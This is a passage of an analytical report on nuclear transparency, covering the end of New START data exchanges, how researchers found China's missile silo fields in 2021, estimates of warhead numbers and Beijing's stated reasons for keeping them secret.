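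That generosity soon ended. On 1 June 2023 the United States announced that, as countermeasures, it would withhold its six-monthly data, its notifications on the status and location of its forces, and its test-flight data, and would no longer admit Russian inspectors.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump praised the idea but never formally answered. The offer concerned only the limits, so accepting it would not by itself have restored the data exchange. Just before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control now had to include China (Kyiv Independent, *Russia claims US 'ignored' offers to extend nuclear arms control agreement*, 2026). In late September 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks on a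 replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

The United States and Russia no longer exchange data on their arsenals. Advance notices of missile launches and major bomber exercises may be an exception, because they fall under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 respectively. It is less clear whether both governments still send them. On the day New START expired, a Russian military analyst told TASS that launch notices ought to continue (*Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*, 2026). Launch notices help early-warning crews recognise a test but reveal almost nothing about the size of an arsenal.

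### Reciprocity and China's absence

The United States gave data to Russia much more consistently than it published its stockpile total. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration refused to release the total but kept telling Russia where American missiles were. Withholding that data would have violated New START, and the United States would have lost the Russian data it received in return.

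After Russia stopped providing its own data, the United States voluntarily published one more treaty count, for March 2023. It has published none since, although it did release new stockpile totals in 2024. This suggests that the American government regards detailed information about its forces as something to trade, and that its willingness to publish a stockpile total is little evidence of whether it would give away the detail.

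The exchange also suited two countries with similar forces. In September 2022 the United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549, so each disclosed about as much as it learned. China was not a party, and neither country offered it the same exchange. American officials have since demanded that China join talks on limiting its much smaller arsenal, but they have not offered to exchange data on these terms. China's behaviour during the treaty's lifetime therefore cannot show how it would have answered such an offer.

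Only about 34 of China's estimated 620 warheads are deployed, so a count under New START rules would have missed nearly all of them. But the rules would have required China to declare each new silo. Under the treaty, a new silo became reportable once its door was installed and closed, and the builder then had five days to give the other side its location.

### Doubts about the exchange's value

Trump objected that New START placed no obligations on China. Other critics said that it did not cover stored and shorter-range warheads, or that its checks were weaker than START's. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the monitoring system as less costly and complex than the earlier one. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes, for example, that it had no permanent monitors at missile factories. Russia was also able to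 cut off the data when it chose, and did so when relations were worst and the United States most wanted the information.

In its 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, the State Department said the exchanges gave each side a "very detailed picture" of the other's forces, which inspections then confirmed. The department had negotiated the treaty and could be expected to praise it. A better test of the exchanges' value is what American officials could still say about Russia's forces as they lost each source of information.

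At the end of 2022, American officials had gone almost three years without inspections but were still receiving data. They judged that Russia was likely below the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, they also warned that the lack of inspections was making this harder to verify. Two years later, with neither data nor inspections, they could confidently rule out only a large breach.

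The critics are therefore right that the United States could have noticed a large Russian build-up without the treaty. But it lost the ability to detect a small one, of perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred warheads. That loss matters a great deal to a government enforcing a limit of exactly 1,550 warheads, but less to one that only wants to know whether its rival is pulling far ahead.

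## The silo fields found in 2021

Unlike Russia under New START, China never sent the United States a list of its missiles, so outsiders had to discover its build-up themselves. In the summer of 2021, three groups of American researchers announced they had found silo fields under construction in the deserts of northern China. A silo field is a group of underground launch tubes for long-range missiles, spaced kilometres apart. Until then China had operated about 20 silos, all for the DF-5, an old liquid-fuelled ICBM, along with roughly 100 road-mobile launchers. The three new fields have about 320 silos in total.

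### Three discoveries in six weeks

Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found the first field near Yumen in Gansu province. He had earlier worked with Jeffrey Lewis on a map of China's missile units. The *Washington Post* reported the discovery on 30 June. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth counted 120 silos under construction across about 700 square miles.

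Lewis and Eveleth worked from images taken by Planet, a company whose small satellites photograph the same ground almost every day. The images show details down to about three metres, which is too coarse to show a silo hatch but sharp enough to show a large shelter. Sharper satellites cover only about 30 square miles at a time, so it would take more than 20 of their images to cover the Yumen field, and someone would first have to know where to point them. The daily images also helped to date the work. Lewis and Eveleth first said that building began after February 2021, but they later found from older images that it had started in March 2020.

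Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists spotted the second field, near Hami in Xinjiang, 380 km north-west of Yumen. The *New York Times* reported it on 26 July. According to the federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*, workers had built domes over at least 14 silos and cleared the ground for another 19. The headline figure of 110 silos came from the outline of the grid, so about 70 per cent of those silos were still projected.

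The third discovery came from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force. In *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*, Rod Lee used images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 mission to identify at least 29 sites, 13 of them with domes, in Hanggin Banner, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. China's missile force usually deploys launchers in multiples of six or twelve, so Lee expected at least 30 to 36 silos. Later counts give 90 silos at Hanggin Banner, which analysts now usually call the Yulin field, 120 at Hami and 110 at Yumen.

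Researchers reported each new silo field sooner after construction began. Work at Yumen had been going on for fifteen months when the discovery became public, though most of it dated from the last four or five. The delay was under five months at Hami. By the time of the Hanggin Banner discovery, researchers knew what to look for, and the delay was about three months, based on the 12 August announcement date given in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021).

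### Why the sites looked like silos

The main clue was the shelters, which analysts had already seen at Jilantai, a missile training area in Inner Mongolia. In August 2019, satellite images of one site there showed a deep hole six metres wide inside a shallower one 14 to 15 metres wide. A month later, a shelter covered it. Other images showed curved sections of silo wall on the ground nearby. The analysts therefore knew that the shelters at Jilantai covered silos under construction, and identical shelters at Yumen and Hami suggested the same work there.

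A dome by itself is weak evidence of a missile silo. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* compares the common type to the inflatable covers used for indoor tennis courts. Each dome of this type measured about 4,125 square metres and had one airlock for people and another for vehicles. The domes at Hanggin Banner were round, so they matched those at Jilantai less closely, and Lee also relied on the spacing and the pattern of digging.

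Neighbouring sites were about 3 km apart, in a nearly regular grid. Spacing silos this far apart makes it harder for one incoming warhead to destroy two of them, and few civilian projects need so much empty land around each building. Yumen also had what looked like underground launch control centres, each with trenches running to ten of the sites, presumably for communications cables. In a few places, satellites had photographed a round hole before the shelter went up.

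Wind farms were the most likely source of a false alarm, because China builds them in the same deserts and their rows of foundations can look like silo sites from a distance. The Federation checked a wind farm near the Hanggin Banner field and found that its structures were much smaller and closer together than the suspected silos.

By late 2021, workers had removed more than 40 of the shelters, including at least 29 at Yumen. This revealed what appeared to be silo hatches on raised mounds of earth, with small service buildings and access roads wide enough for missile trucks to turn. At Jilantai, a satellite had photographed what looked like a crew loading a missile. The Federation still wrote of "suspected" silos and warned readers about confirmation bias. It had good reason to be careful because all three groups had reasoned from the same example at Jilantai, so a mistake there would have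 misled all of them.

The amateurs and academics who identified the silo fields were right, and American military officials soon treated the fields as part of China's nuclear programme. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military first gave the fields' location and layout in December 2025. The amateurs and academics had published the same information more than four years earlier.

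### What Beijing said

The Chinese government did not announce the fields, and once they were public it neither confirmed nor denied that they contained silos. On 30 July 2021, the Foreign Ministry told the Associated Press that it was "not aware" of the situation at Hami, which may have been true of the diplomats who were asked.

In November 2025, Beijing published a white paper on arms control. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that it was China's first comprehensive statement on the subject since the silos were discovered and that it did not acknowledge a build-up. In the paper, China said it was improving its early warning, its rapid response and its forces' ability to survive an attack. It also said that it keeps its nuclear forces at "the minimum level required for national security" and never takes part in arms races.

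Chinese officials have used much the same language since. In June 2026, a day after SIPRI published new findings on the silos, the Defence Ministry's spokesman repeated the phrase about a minimum level and dismissed "unfounded speculation and propaganda", as Mahmud (2026) reported for Anadolu Agency. He did not say which claims were wrong or give a number. Beijing has never said what the "minimum level" is, so the claim is hard to dispute. It could describe the 290 warheads China is thought to have had in 2019 or the 620 it is thought to have now.

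Beijing had not explained the silos, so others offered their own interpretations. Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces, called them a "strategic breakout". The Federation listed nine possible motives, including surviving a first strike, getting past American missile defences and gaining national prestige, but could not say which mattered most.

### From silos to warheads

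For 320 silos, different assumptions about how many hold missiles and how many warheads each missile carries give warhead totals that vary by a factor of nine.

| Assumption | Warheads for the three fields | China's total stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the silos filled, one warhead per missile | 107 | about 580 |
| All filled, one warhead per missile | 320 | about 790 |
| All filled, three warheads per missile | 960 | about 1,430 |

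The last column adds about 470 warheads for the rest of China's forces. That is what remains of the estimate of 620 after subtracting the 150 that Kristensen and Korda assign to the new fields. (The first total is below 620 because they think China has already made more than 107 warheads for the silos.)

The Federation did a similar calculation in July 2021, when it knew of only two fields. It put the number of warheads on Chinese ICBMs at about 185. Filling 230 new silos with single-warhead missiles would raise that to 415, and giving each of those missiles three warheads would raise it to 875.

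The high figure now looks less likely than it did then. In 2021 many analysts expected the silos to hold the DF-41, which can carry several warheads. The Pentagon has since said the silos hold DF-31-class missiles, and Kristensen and Korda do not think the missiles in the fields carry more than one warhead each. China has been able to put multiple warheads on a missile since the early 1980s but waited until 2014 to do so, and it has apparently used the technology less than it could have. It could still put more warheads on the missiles in the fields, and satellites might not detect the change because all the work would take place inside a silo or a closed building.

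China seems to keep nearly all its warheads in storage, so a silo that holds a missile might not hold a warhead. When analysts "assign" a warhead to a silo, they mean that China has probably made one for the missile there.

Those assignments depend heavily on Pentagon reporting. In March 2025, Kristensen and colleagues assigned 30 warheads to the new silos and put another 132 in a separate category for weapons still entering service. Their figures for January 2026 were 150 and 19. The silo estimate had grown fivefold, but the combined total had risen only from 162 to 169. The analysts had mostly moved warheads they already believed to exist from the second category to the first, after the Pentagon reported that China was filling the silos.

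Comparing launchers can therefore be misleading. In August 2021, Lee noted that China's projected number of ICBM launchers was close to or above the number of deployed American ICBMs, and suggested that China was on its way to parity in delivery systems. He was right about the launchers, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 China had more of them than either the United States or Russia. But its nuclear stockpile was about a sixth the size of the American one.

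### Were the silos decoys?

When the Yumen field was discovered, Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that China would have many more silos than missiles. Eveleth was neutral. The idea came from an American plan of the late 1970s for the MX missile, in which the Air Force would have moved 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters. The Soviet Union could not have known which shelters were occupied, so it would have had to attack all of them.

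Empty silos are much cheaper than missiles, and an attacker may have to use as many warheads on an empty silo as on a full one. If China hid 100 missiles among 320 silos, an attacker who aimed two warheads at each silo would need 640 warheads, or more than six for every missile destroyed. The 400 deployed American ICBMs have one warhead each, so they could not carry out this attack alone.

China had also used decoy silos before. It studied the American scheme in the 1980s, according to a 1992 article that Lewis and Eveleth cite, and then protected its DF-5s more cheaply by digging shallow holes and disguising them as silos. The layout at Yumen resembled the American plan much more than it resembled China's older missile bases. Vipin Narang, a nuclear strategist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the *New York Times* that China did not have to fill every silo it built.

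If the hypothesis is right, the number of loaded silos should stop rising well short of 320. The Pentagon reported in December 2024 that China had loaded "at least some" of the silos, and a year later that it had likely loaded more than 100. In announcing its 2026 yearbook, SIPRI said that China had loaded "hundreds of missiles" into the three fields by January 2026.

The announcement should not count for much, because the yearbook chapter behind it cites only the Pentagon's figure of more than 100 missiles. Korda, who co-wrote that chapter, doubts that satellite images can confirm even this lower figure. In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) says that the Federation regularly monitors the fields and has not found enough evidence to corroborate it, though the Pentagon may have used intercepted communications or human sources. A satellite can photograph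 a missile being loaded only if it passes over while the crew is at work, so the lack of images is weak evidence that the silos are empty.

Even 100 missiles would rule out the extreme version of the hypothesis, because the three fields would hold only 14 at the American ratio of one missile for every 23 shelters. The present figures fit a milder version, in which China leaves a third or half of the silos empty, but they also fit a force that is filling up slowly. Poor workmanship may be one reason for any slow progress, as the Pentagon says corruption led to faulty lids on some silos. Kristensen and Korda evidently expect China to fill most of the silos eventually, since they regard the present 150 warheads as about half of the final number, which would be roughly one per silo.

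### The Pentagon's estimates and forecasts

The silos changed what American officials expected of China. In May 2019, before anyone outside government knew about the fields, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that the Chinese stockpile would at least double within a decade. In its annual reports, the Pentagon then raised both its estimate of the current stockpile and its forecast of future growth, and eventually dropped its forecast for 2035.

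| Pentagon report | Warheads China had | Warheads China was expected to have |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | low 200s | |
| 2021 | | 700 by 2027, possibly 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | over 400 | about 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | over 500 | over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | over 600 | over 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | low 600s, through 2024 | over 1,000 by 2030 |

The 2035 figure seems to have been a straight-line projection. Kristensen and colleagues found that they could reproduce it by assuming that growth would continue at its 2019 to 2021 rate. Going from 400 warheads in 2022 to 1,500 in 2035 means adding about 85 warheads a year, and a stockpile growing at that pace would pass 1,000 shortly before 2030. The forecasts for 2030 and 2035 therefore relied on the same assumption about growth.

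Meeting the Pentagon's 2035 forecast would also require more nuclear material. Kristensen and colleagues judged that China's existing plutonium and highly enriched uranium might be enough for about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but that China would have to produce more to add more than 1,000 warheads by 2035. China is building two reactors that could supply the plutonium. In December 2025 the Pentagon thought the first was probably still being tested and the second was unfinished. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, considers material a weaker constraint than people often assume. The Pentagon has not repeated the 2035 forecast since 2022.

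Some people think even the current forecasts are too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the Pentagon has a poor record of keeping up with China's growth. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". This is a fair description of the period since 2019, but it is wrong about the longer record. The Pentagon's figure roughly tripled in four years, after a forecast that it would at least double in ten. But in 1999, the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have over 460 warheads by 2020, more than twice what the Pentagon reported for that year.

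Some of the tripling may also come from the Pentagon correcting an earlier undercount. SIPRI's estimate for 2020 was about 320 warheads, and the Pentagon's was in the low 200s. If SIPRI was closer, China's arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2026. That is still a very rapid increase, but the Pentagon's figures would overstate the growth rate because they start too low.

Recent growth looks slower. SIPRI's estimate rose from 500 warheads in January 2024 to 600 a year later, which Breaking Defense (2025) described as the fastest expansion of any country. But it rose by about 20 during 2025. Growing from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030 would require adding 76 warheads a year. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* makes the same comparison and notes that the Pentagon did not explain why production slowed in 2024.

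The figure of 20 is weak evidence of a slowdown because SIPRI did not count the warheads that China made in 2025. It also had no new official estimate to compare with its own, since the Pentagon's latest report gives a number only through 2024. The Pentagon's remark about slower production is better evidence, but the same report still expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Both the remark and the forecast could be right if China built the silos first and is waiting to make many of the warheads, but outsiders cannot check this from the silos.

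### Hidden, or meant to be seen

The discoveries can be read as a failure of Chinese secrecy. Beijing did not announce the fields, and workers put shelters over most of the silo sites before starting large-scale digging, removing them only after finishing the more sensitive parts. China had used nets and covers to hide silos from satellites in the 1970s and 1980s. On this reading, it tried to hide them again and was caught because commercial satellites had improved so much.

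The domes seem to have concealed how the silos were built well, but they did not hide the fields themselves. In July 2021, Capella Space used radar to look through one of the domes at Yumen and could make out little besides the airlock. But a grid of hundreds of large, nearly identical domes in an open desert was bound to attract attention, and Chinese planners would have known that American intelligence satellites took sharper images than Planet's. The domes also had an ordinary use, since the sites are exposed to sandstorms and concrete can freeze and crack in winter temperatures below −25°C.

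The other reading is that China wanted its rivals to see the silos. Decoy silos can draw enemy warheads, and a larger force can deter an attack, only if the enemy knows about them. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center suggested in 2021 that Chinese leaders may have decided that a bigger arsenal would make rivals respect China and show more restraint. China could let rivals see the silos without revealing what was in them, so an attacker would have to assume that any of them might hold a missile. Zhang argues that the main purpose of the build-up is to ensure enough weapons survive an American attack. That fits this reading, but it would also fit a force that China had tried to hide.

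Yumen and Hami lie deeper inland than any of China's older ICBM bases, but this doesn't settle whether China was trying to hide them. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the location puts them beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. If China had mainly wanted to avoid detection, it could have built more mobile launchers or dug tunnels in the mountains.

The evidence suggests that Beijing expected foreign governments to see the silos and went ahead anyway. It is harder to show that Beijing built them in order to be seen, because it could have announced a larger force if it wanted credit for one. It may have cared about protecting the missiles and accepted that the construction would be visible. It may also have been content for the Pentagon to know about the silos, but not for newspapers to print maps of them.

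At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed a vehicle carrying a missile canister marked "DF-31BJ". Korda thinks the "J" probably stands for *jing*, or "well", the Chinese military's word for a silo, and that the vehicle may be used to load missiles into the new silos. The white paper published less than three months later did not mention the silos.

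## Why Beijing says it will not give numbers

China has never acknowledged the silo fields, but its officials have explained in general terms why they will not say how many warheads it has. Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, gave the fullest explanation in an October 2020 interview with the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. The ministry published the transcript as *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020).

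Fu distinguished between transparency about doctrine and transparency about numbers. He said China was the most open of the nuclear-weapon states about doctrine, because it had promised unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first and kept them only to deter or answer a nuclear attack. But he said it needed "a certain degree of ambiguity" about numbers, because its force was very small, while the United States had some 6,000 warheads, refused to rule out using them first, was building missile defences and planned to put intermediate-range missiles near China. He concluded that nobody could expect China to be open about both doctrine and numbers.

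The interviewer, Elena Chernenko, asked about a claim by Marshall Billingslea, the American arms-control envoy, that China might already have 1,000 warheads. Fu replied that the Pentagon had just reported a number in the low 200s, and that he hoped Billingslea had read the report. He would not confirm either figure. Fu used an American estimate to show that China's arsenal was small, while arguing that its size should stay uncertain. Both positions make sense only if Beijing is willing to let rivals know the rough size of its arsenal but not the exact size.

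In January 2022, Fu briefed reporters on a joint statement by the leaders of China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the ministry's summary, *Fu Cong Holds a Briefing for Chinese and Foreign Media* (2022), he wanted the five to talk more about missile defence, outer space, cyberspace, artificial intelligence and the role of nuclear weapons in their security policies. His list of topics did not include the size of their arsenals. The summary mentions that he took questions on China's nuclear policy but leaves out his answers.

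In its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China says that each state should disclose information voluntarily and in light of its own security, and that for now "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It presents its no-first-use pledge as the most practical measure of this kind. As further evidence of restraint, it mentions that it has conducted the fewest nuclear tests of any nuclear-weapon state and has closed weapons facilities in Chongqing and Qinghai.

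This passage does not repeat Fu's argument that ambiguity protects a small force. That argument had become harder to make, because by the Pentagon's count the arsenal had roughly tripled since Fu called it "extremely limited". But the omission may mean little, since a white paper is more formal than an interview. The rest of the language has hardly changed. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry 2025) compares the white paper with China's arms-control white papers of 1995 and 2005 and finds the same no-first-use pledge and promise of a minimum force in all three.

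### Intentions and numbers

The claim that intentions matter more than numbers has some merit. Britain does not worry about French warheads, however many there are. If China would never use nuclear weapons first, a country that is not planning a nuclear attack on it has little to fear whether China has 200 warheads or 600.

But a government can easily make such a pledge and abandon it overnight, so other governments look at its forces for signs that it will keep it. For decades China's forces made the pledge more credible, because they were small and China kept the warheads separate from the missiles. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Chinese Nuclear Policy* (2024) that China is moving from its traditionally low state of alert towards rapid response and possibly launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors detect an incoming attack. A country can adopt launch on warning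 without breaking a no-first-use pledge, but sensors can be wrong, and missiles that are ready to launch within minutes are also ready for a first strike.

Fu was also treating restraint as if it were transparency. The United States openly says that it might use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances. Beijing dislikes that policy, but the policy is no secret. (It does leave more to guess at than China's pledge, since nobody outside the American government knows exactly which circumstances would count.)

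Beijing does not judge the United States by its stated intentions either. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao 2026) says that Chinese analysts are unconvinced by Washington's denials that it wants to fight and win a nuclear war. They point to American interest in "damage limitation", or weakening an enemy's retaliatory strike, and to American scholars' debates about whether the United States could disarm its rivals. Most of the threats Fu listed were weapons that the United States had or planned to build. By the same reasoning, China's weapons are evidence of its intentions.

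A bigger problem is that China is not very transparent even by the standard it prefers, which is openness about intentions. It has not said how large it plans to make its arsenal, the intention other governments most want to know. It could announce a ceiling without revealing its current total or where any weapon is. *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?*, an article in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says the rest of the world has to guess both the reason for the expansion and its end point.

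### How ambiguity could protect a small force

Fu bases the case for ambiguity on survivability. A small nuclear force deters an attack if the attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. An attacker who knows how many weapons there are, and where, can be more confident of doing so. Disclosure therefore harms the weaker side more than the stronger one.

A small nuclear force can deter an attack if some of it survives. Zhang recounts that in 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. On that view, even a handful of surviving weapons would be enough. But a very small force might not have a handful left. Suppose an attacker knows where every missile is and has a 98 per cent chance, an invented figure, of destroying each one independently of the others.

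| Missiles in the force | Chance that the attacker destroys all of them | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 per cent | 0.4 |
| 100 | 13 per cent | 2 |
| 300 | 0.2 per cent | 6 |

China had about 20 silos before it built the new fields. An attacker with missile defences might also hope to shoot down the few missiles that survived a first strike, which is why Fu brought up missile defence when asked about numbers.

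Locations help an attacker, who cannot hit a mobile launcher without finding it. A total is less obviously useful, but an attacker might use it to work out how many weapons it has not found. Suppose American intelligence has located 190 Chinese weapons. If China truthfully declares 200, ten are missing, and advisers might tell a president that missile defences could stop ten. If the total could be anything up to 300, as many as 110 could be missing, and an attack would look reckless.

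This example is the best case for Fu's argument, but it works only if the attacker trusts the declaration. A government thinking of starting a nuclear war would be rash to rely on its enemy's count, which it could not check. A state can also publish a ceiling instead of an exact number, as Britain and France have done with arsenals smaller than China's is now. Fu's answer was that those two countries have strong allies and China does not, which is a real difference. Britain and France have also become more secretive since he spoke, so they are now weaker examples of small nuclear powers that can safely be open.

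An official total would give away less if foreigners already had a good estimate. Wu Riqiang, now a professor at Tsinghua University, uses the term "passive transparency" for information that foreign governments, journalists and academics release about China's forces. In his chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, he describes the Federation of American Scientists' estimate as the most credible public one and considers such work accurate enough for policy analysis.

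Wu wrote before the silo fields existed, when the arsenal was smaller and steadier. About a quarter of the present estimate depends on what analysts assume about the new silos, so American officials would probably learn more from an official total now than then. But the total would be less useful for planning a disarming attack, because even the 460 or so warheads that don't depend on those assumptions are a lot to destroy at once.

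The claim that disclosure harms the weaker side more is persuasive. If both countries published accurate totals, American planners would learn a little about their chances of disarming China. Chinese planners have no prospect of destroying 3,700 American warheads, so the American total would not help them plan a disarming strike. Beijing therefore cannot infer from the American example that publishing is safe for a weaker country.

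### Whether a larger force needs less secrecy

If secrecy protects a small force, China should need less secrecy as its force grows. Suppose an attack would destroy 95 per cent of China's warheads. Ten would survive out of 200, 31 out of 620, and 50 out of 1,000. That many surviving warheads would deter the attacker even if it knew the exact total.

*How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) summarises an article that Wu published that year in *International Security*. China used to see most measures for reducing nuclear risks as harmful because they would make its retaliatory force less secure, but Wu thinks it may now be confident enough in its arsenal to take part in them. Robert Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, finds hints of this in the white paper. However, he says that China was never likely to reveal much about its arsenal, and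 that doing so would not necessarily be a good sign, since it could mean that China was moving away from its defensive posture.

China's history shows that a Chinese government satisfied with its arsenal will not necessarily become more open about it. Zhang writes that Chinese leaders built their early force mainly against the Soviet Union. In the 1980s they judged it sufficient because it could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped building weapons and producing the uranium and plutonium for them. They still did not publish the number of weapons they had. However, they may have believed the force was sufficient only because nobody could count it, and it had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States.

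It is also unclear how large an arsenal would satisfy the present government. According to Zhang, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. He expects the final size to depend heavily on how far the United States develops its missile defences and its ability to destroy Chinese nuclear weapons before launch. If so, Chinese leaders could have 1,000 warheads and still feel insecure because of Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump proposed in January 2025.

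The Strategist correctly objects that China's expansion began years before Trump proposed Golden Dome. But Fu was already complaining about American missile defences in 2020, so Beijing's fear may well be sincere.

Launch on warning would also weaken the case for secrecy, because missiles that leave their silos before the enemy's warheads arrive can survive an attack even if the enemy knows exactly where the silos are. Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India* points out that relying on this is dangerous because leaders would have minutes rather than hours to decide whether an attack was real.

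### Whether secrecy makes rivals assume the worst

Chernenko suggested to Fu that ambiguity let American officials claim that China was rapidly expanding its arsenal. Fu answered that every nuclear-weapon state was modernising its forces and that China would keep only the minimum it needed. China had the money and technology to expand, he said, but "It is our strategic choice not to pursue that path." By then, the Yumen silo field had been under construction for seven months.

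Fu may not have known about Yumen, but foreign governments now have good reason to discount similar reassurances, and without a number or a credible promise they tend to plan for a large force. The Strategist speculates that China would need about 5,000 warheads for rough parity with the United States, far more than any Pentagon forecast. Zhao sees the same habit on both sides. American officials increasingly fear that China would use nuclear weapons first, partly because they regard its build-up as unexplained. If they respond with more warheads or better missile defences, Beijing's secrecy will have made its own force less safe.

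Publishing the total would have prevented only some of this. If China had declared 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 in 2026 (the outside estimates), it would have confirmed that its arsenal had more than doubled. American planners would have worried about the growth and doubted the figures. An official number would mainly have helped to rebut wild overestimates, such as the claim of 1,000 warheads in 2020.

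Beijing may not mind being overestimated, though. According to *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* in Foreign Affairs, the Chinese government believes that a stronger nuclear force will make American officials treat China as a peer and avoid challenging its core interests, such as Taiwan. It sees Washington's more cautious behaviour since Trump returned to office as proof. Leaders who believe this have little reason to relieve American anxiety. The article argues that they are mistaken, and that China's refusal of serious talks and transparency undermines stability even by Beijing's own standards.

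### Enough access to catch cheating

Arms-control agreements usually require more than declaring a number, because each side wants to check the other's declaration. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to explain why rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though doing so could save them money.

Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is monitoring. Each side must see enough of the other's forces to be confident it would notice cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reveal cheating without endangering the inspected side. In many rivalries no such level exists, so both sides keep building weapons even though they would prefer a deal.

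If a treaty limited China to 1,000 warheads, inspectors could not check it by counting silos, because China seems to keep nearly all of its warheads in storage. They would have to visit the storage sites, and the United States would then know where to aim. Russia could show inspectors its missile bases more safely because it had more weapons, including submarines at sea and mobile launchers on the road. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a similar point about South Asia and the Middle East, where relatively small forces would make it harder to combine monitoring with security.

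Technology can make this trade-off easier or harder. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman identifies three things that matter: how much a state can see without the other side's permission, how well the inspected side can control what inspectors learn, and how easily it can conceal weapons. During New START inspections, for example, Russia and the United States put covers over their warheads to control what inspectors learned.

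Anyone can buy satellite images that show the Chinese silos. China could declare the number and location of its silos, without revealing which ones held missiles, and tell the United States almost nothing new. Fear of an attack does not easily explain why it has not done so. The trade-off accounts well for China's reluctance to admit inspectors, less well for its refusal to publish a warhead total, and hardly at all for its silence about the silos.

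The trade-off does not rule out agreements. In a book published in 2026, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals willing to try one by making them less certain how the other side will behave. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring as a hedge. Those that expect to be deceived take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive inspections. The United States would probably want intensive inspections of China, which are the hardest kind for China to accept.

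### Other reasons for keeping quiet

China's silence about its past arsenals also suggests that survivability does not fully explain its secrecy. It has never said how many warheads it had in 1985, for example, although that number would be almost useless to an attacker today. The United States has published its own Cold War totals. Wu describes many works on the history of the Chinese programme that the government has released or approved since the 1980s, including official histories, memoirs and biographies. These books usually refer to missiles by code names, and readers cannot work out from them how many types of warhead China deploys.

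Foreign analysts could use an old stockpile total to estimate how much plutonium and uranium China had made before it stopped production, and so how many warheads it could build from that material. This is a reason for caution, but a rather weak one for withholding a forty-year-old figure.

Habit and compartmentalisation seem a better explanation. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports Zhao's observation, in his review essay *The Bomb is Back* (2026), that many top Chinese officials and experts are uninformed about the government's nuclear strategy. A diplomat like Fu may therefore not know the number he is refusing to give. Wu describes how a provincial environmental monitoring centre mentioned the DF-41 missile in a routine work report in 2014, apparently by accident. After the news spread, nobody could open the website. If officials treat even a missile's name as secret,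 the stockpile total could stay secret without anyone having recently considered whether it needs to.

Secrecy also leaves Beijing free to expand, because other governments could hold it to any total or ceiling it published. Mokry expects Beijing to resist any arrangement that would cap its growing forces and to combine limited openness about its operations with strict secrecy about its capabilities. But the build-up cannot be the original reason for the secrecy. China had around 200 warheads for decades, according to Zhao's 2024 presentation, and it did not publish the number then either. The build-up may have given Beijing another reason to keep the number secret.

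Finally, China may be saving the number to trade for something. Fu said that China would insist on discussing missile defence in any bilateral dialogue with the United States, and Beijing has wanted a mutual no-first-use agreement since it proposed a treaty in 1994. A warhead count would be a natural offer in return. But there is no public sign that China has ever offered one, even conditionally. Its stated conditions are for joining disarmament talks, not for releasing a number.

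All of these explanations could be partly right. China probably hides the locations of its mobile launchers and warheads so that its force can survive an attack, and this may once have justified hiding the total too. Today China seems to keep the total secret more because its military is used to doing so and its political leaders see no benefit in releasing it.

### Invitations to talk, from 2020 to Shenzhen

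In 2020 the first Trump administration proposed nuclear arms-control talks among the United States, Russia and China. Fu told *Kommersant* that the arsenals were too unequal for such talks to be fair. He said China would be happy to join if the United States first cut its arsenal to a comparable level, but he did not expect that soon, "maybe not in my lifetime". He also suspected that the proposal was a pretext for abandoning New START.

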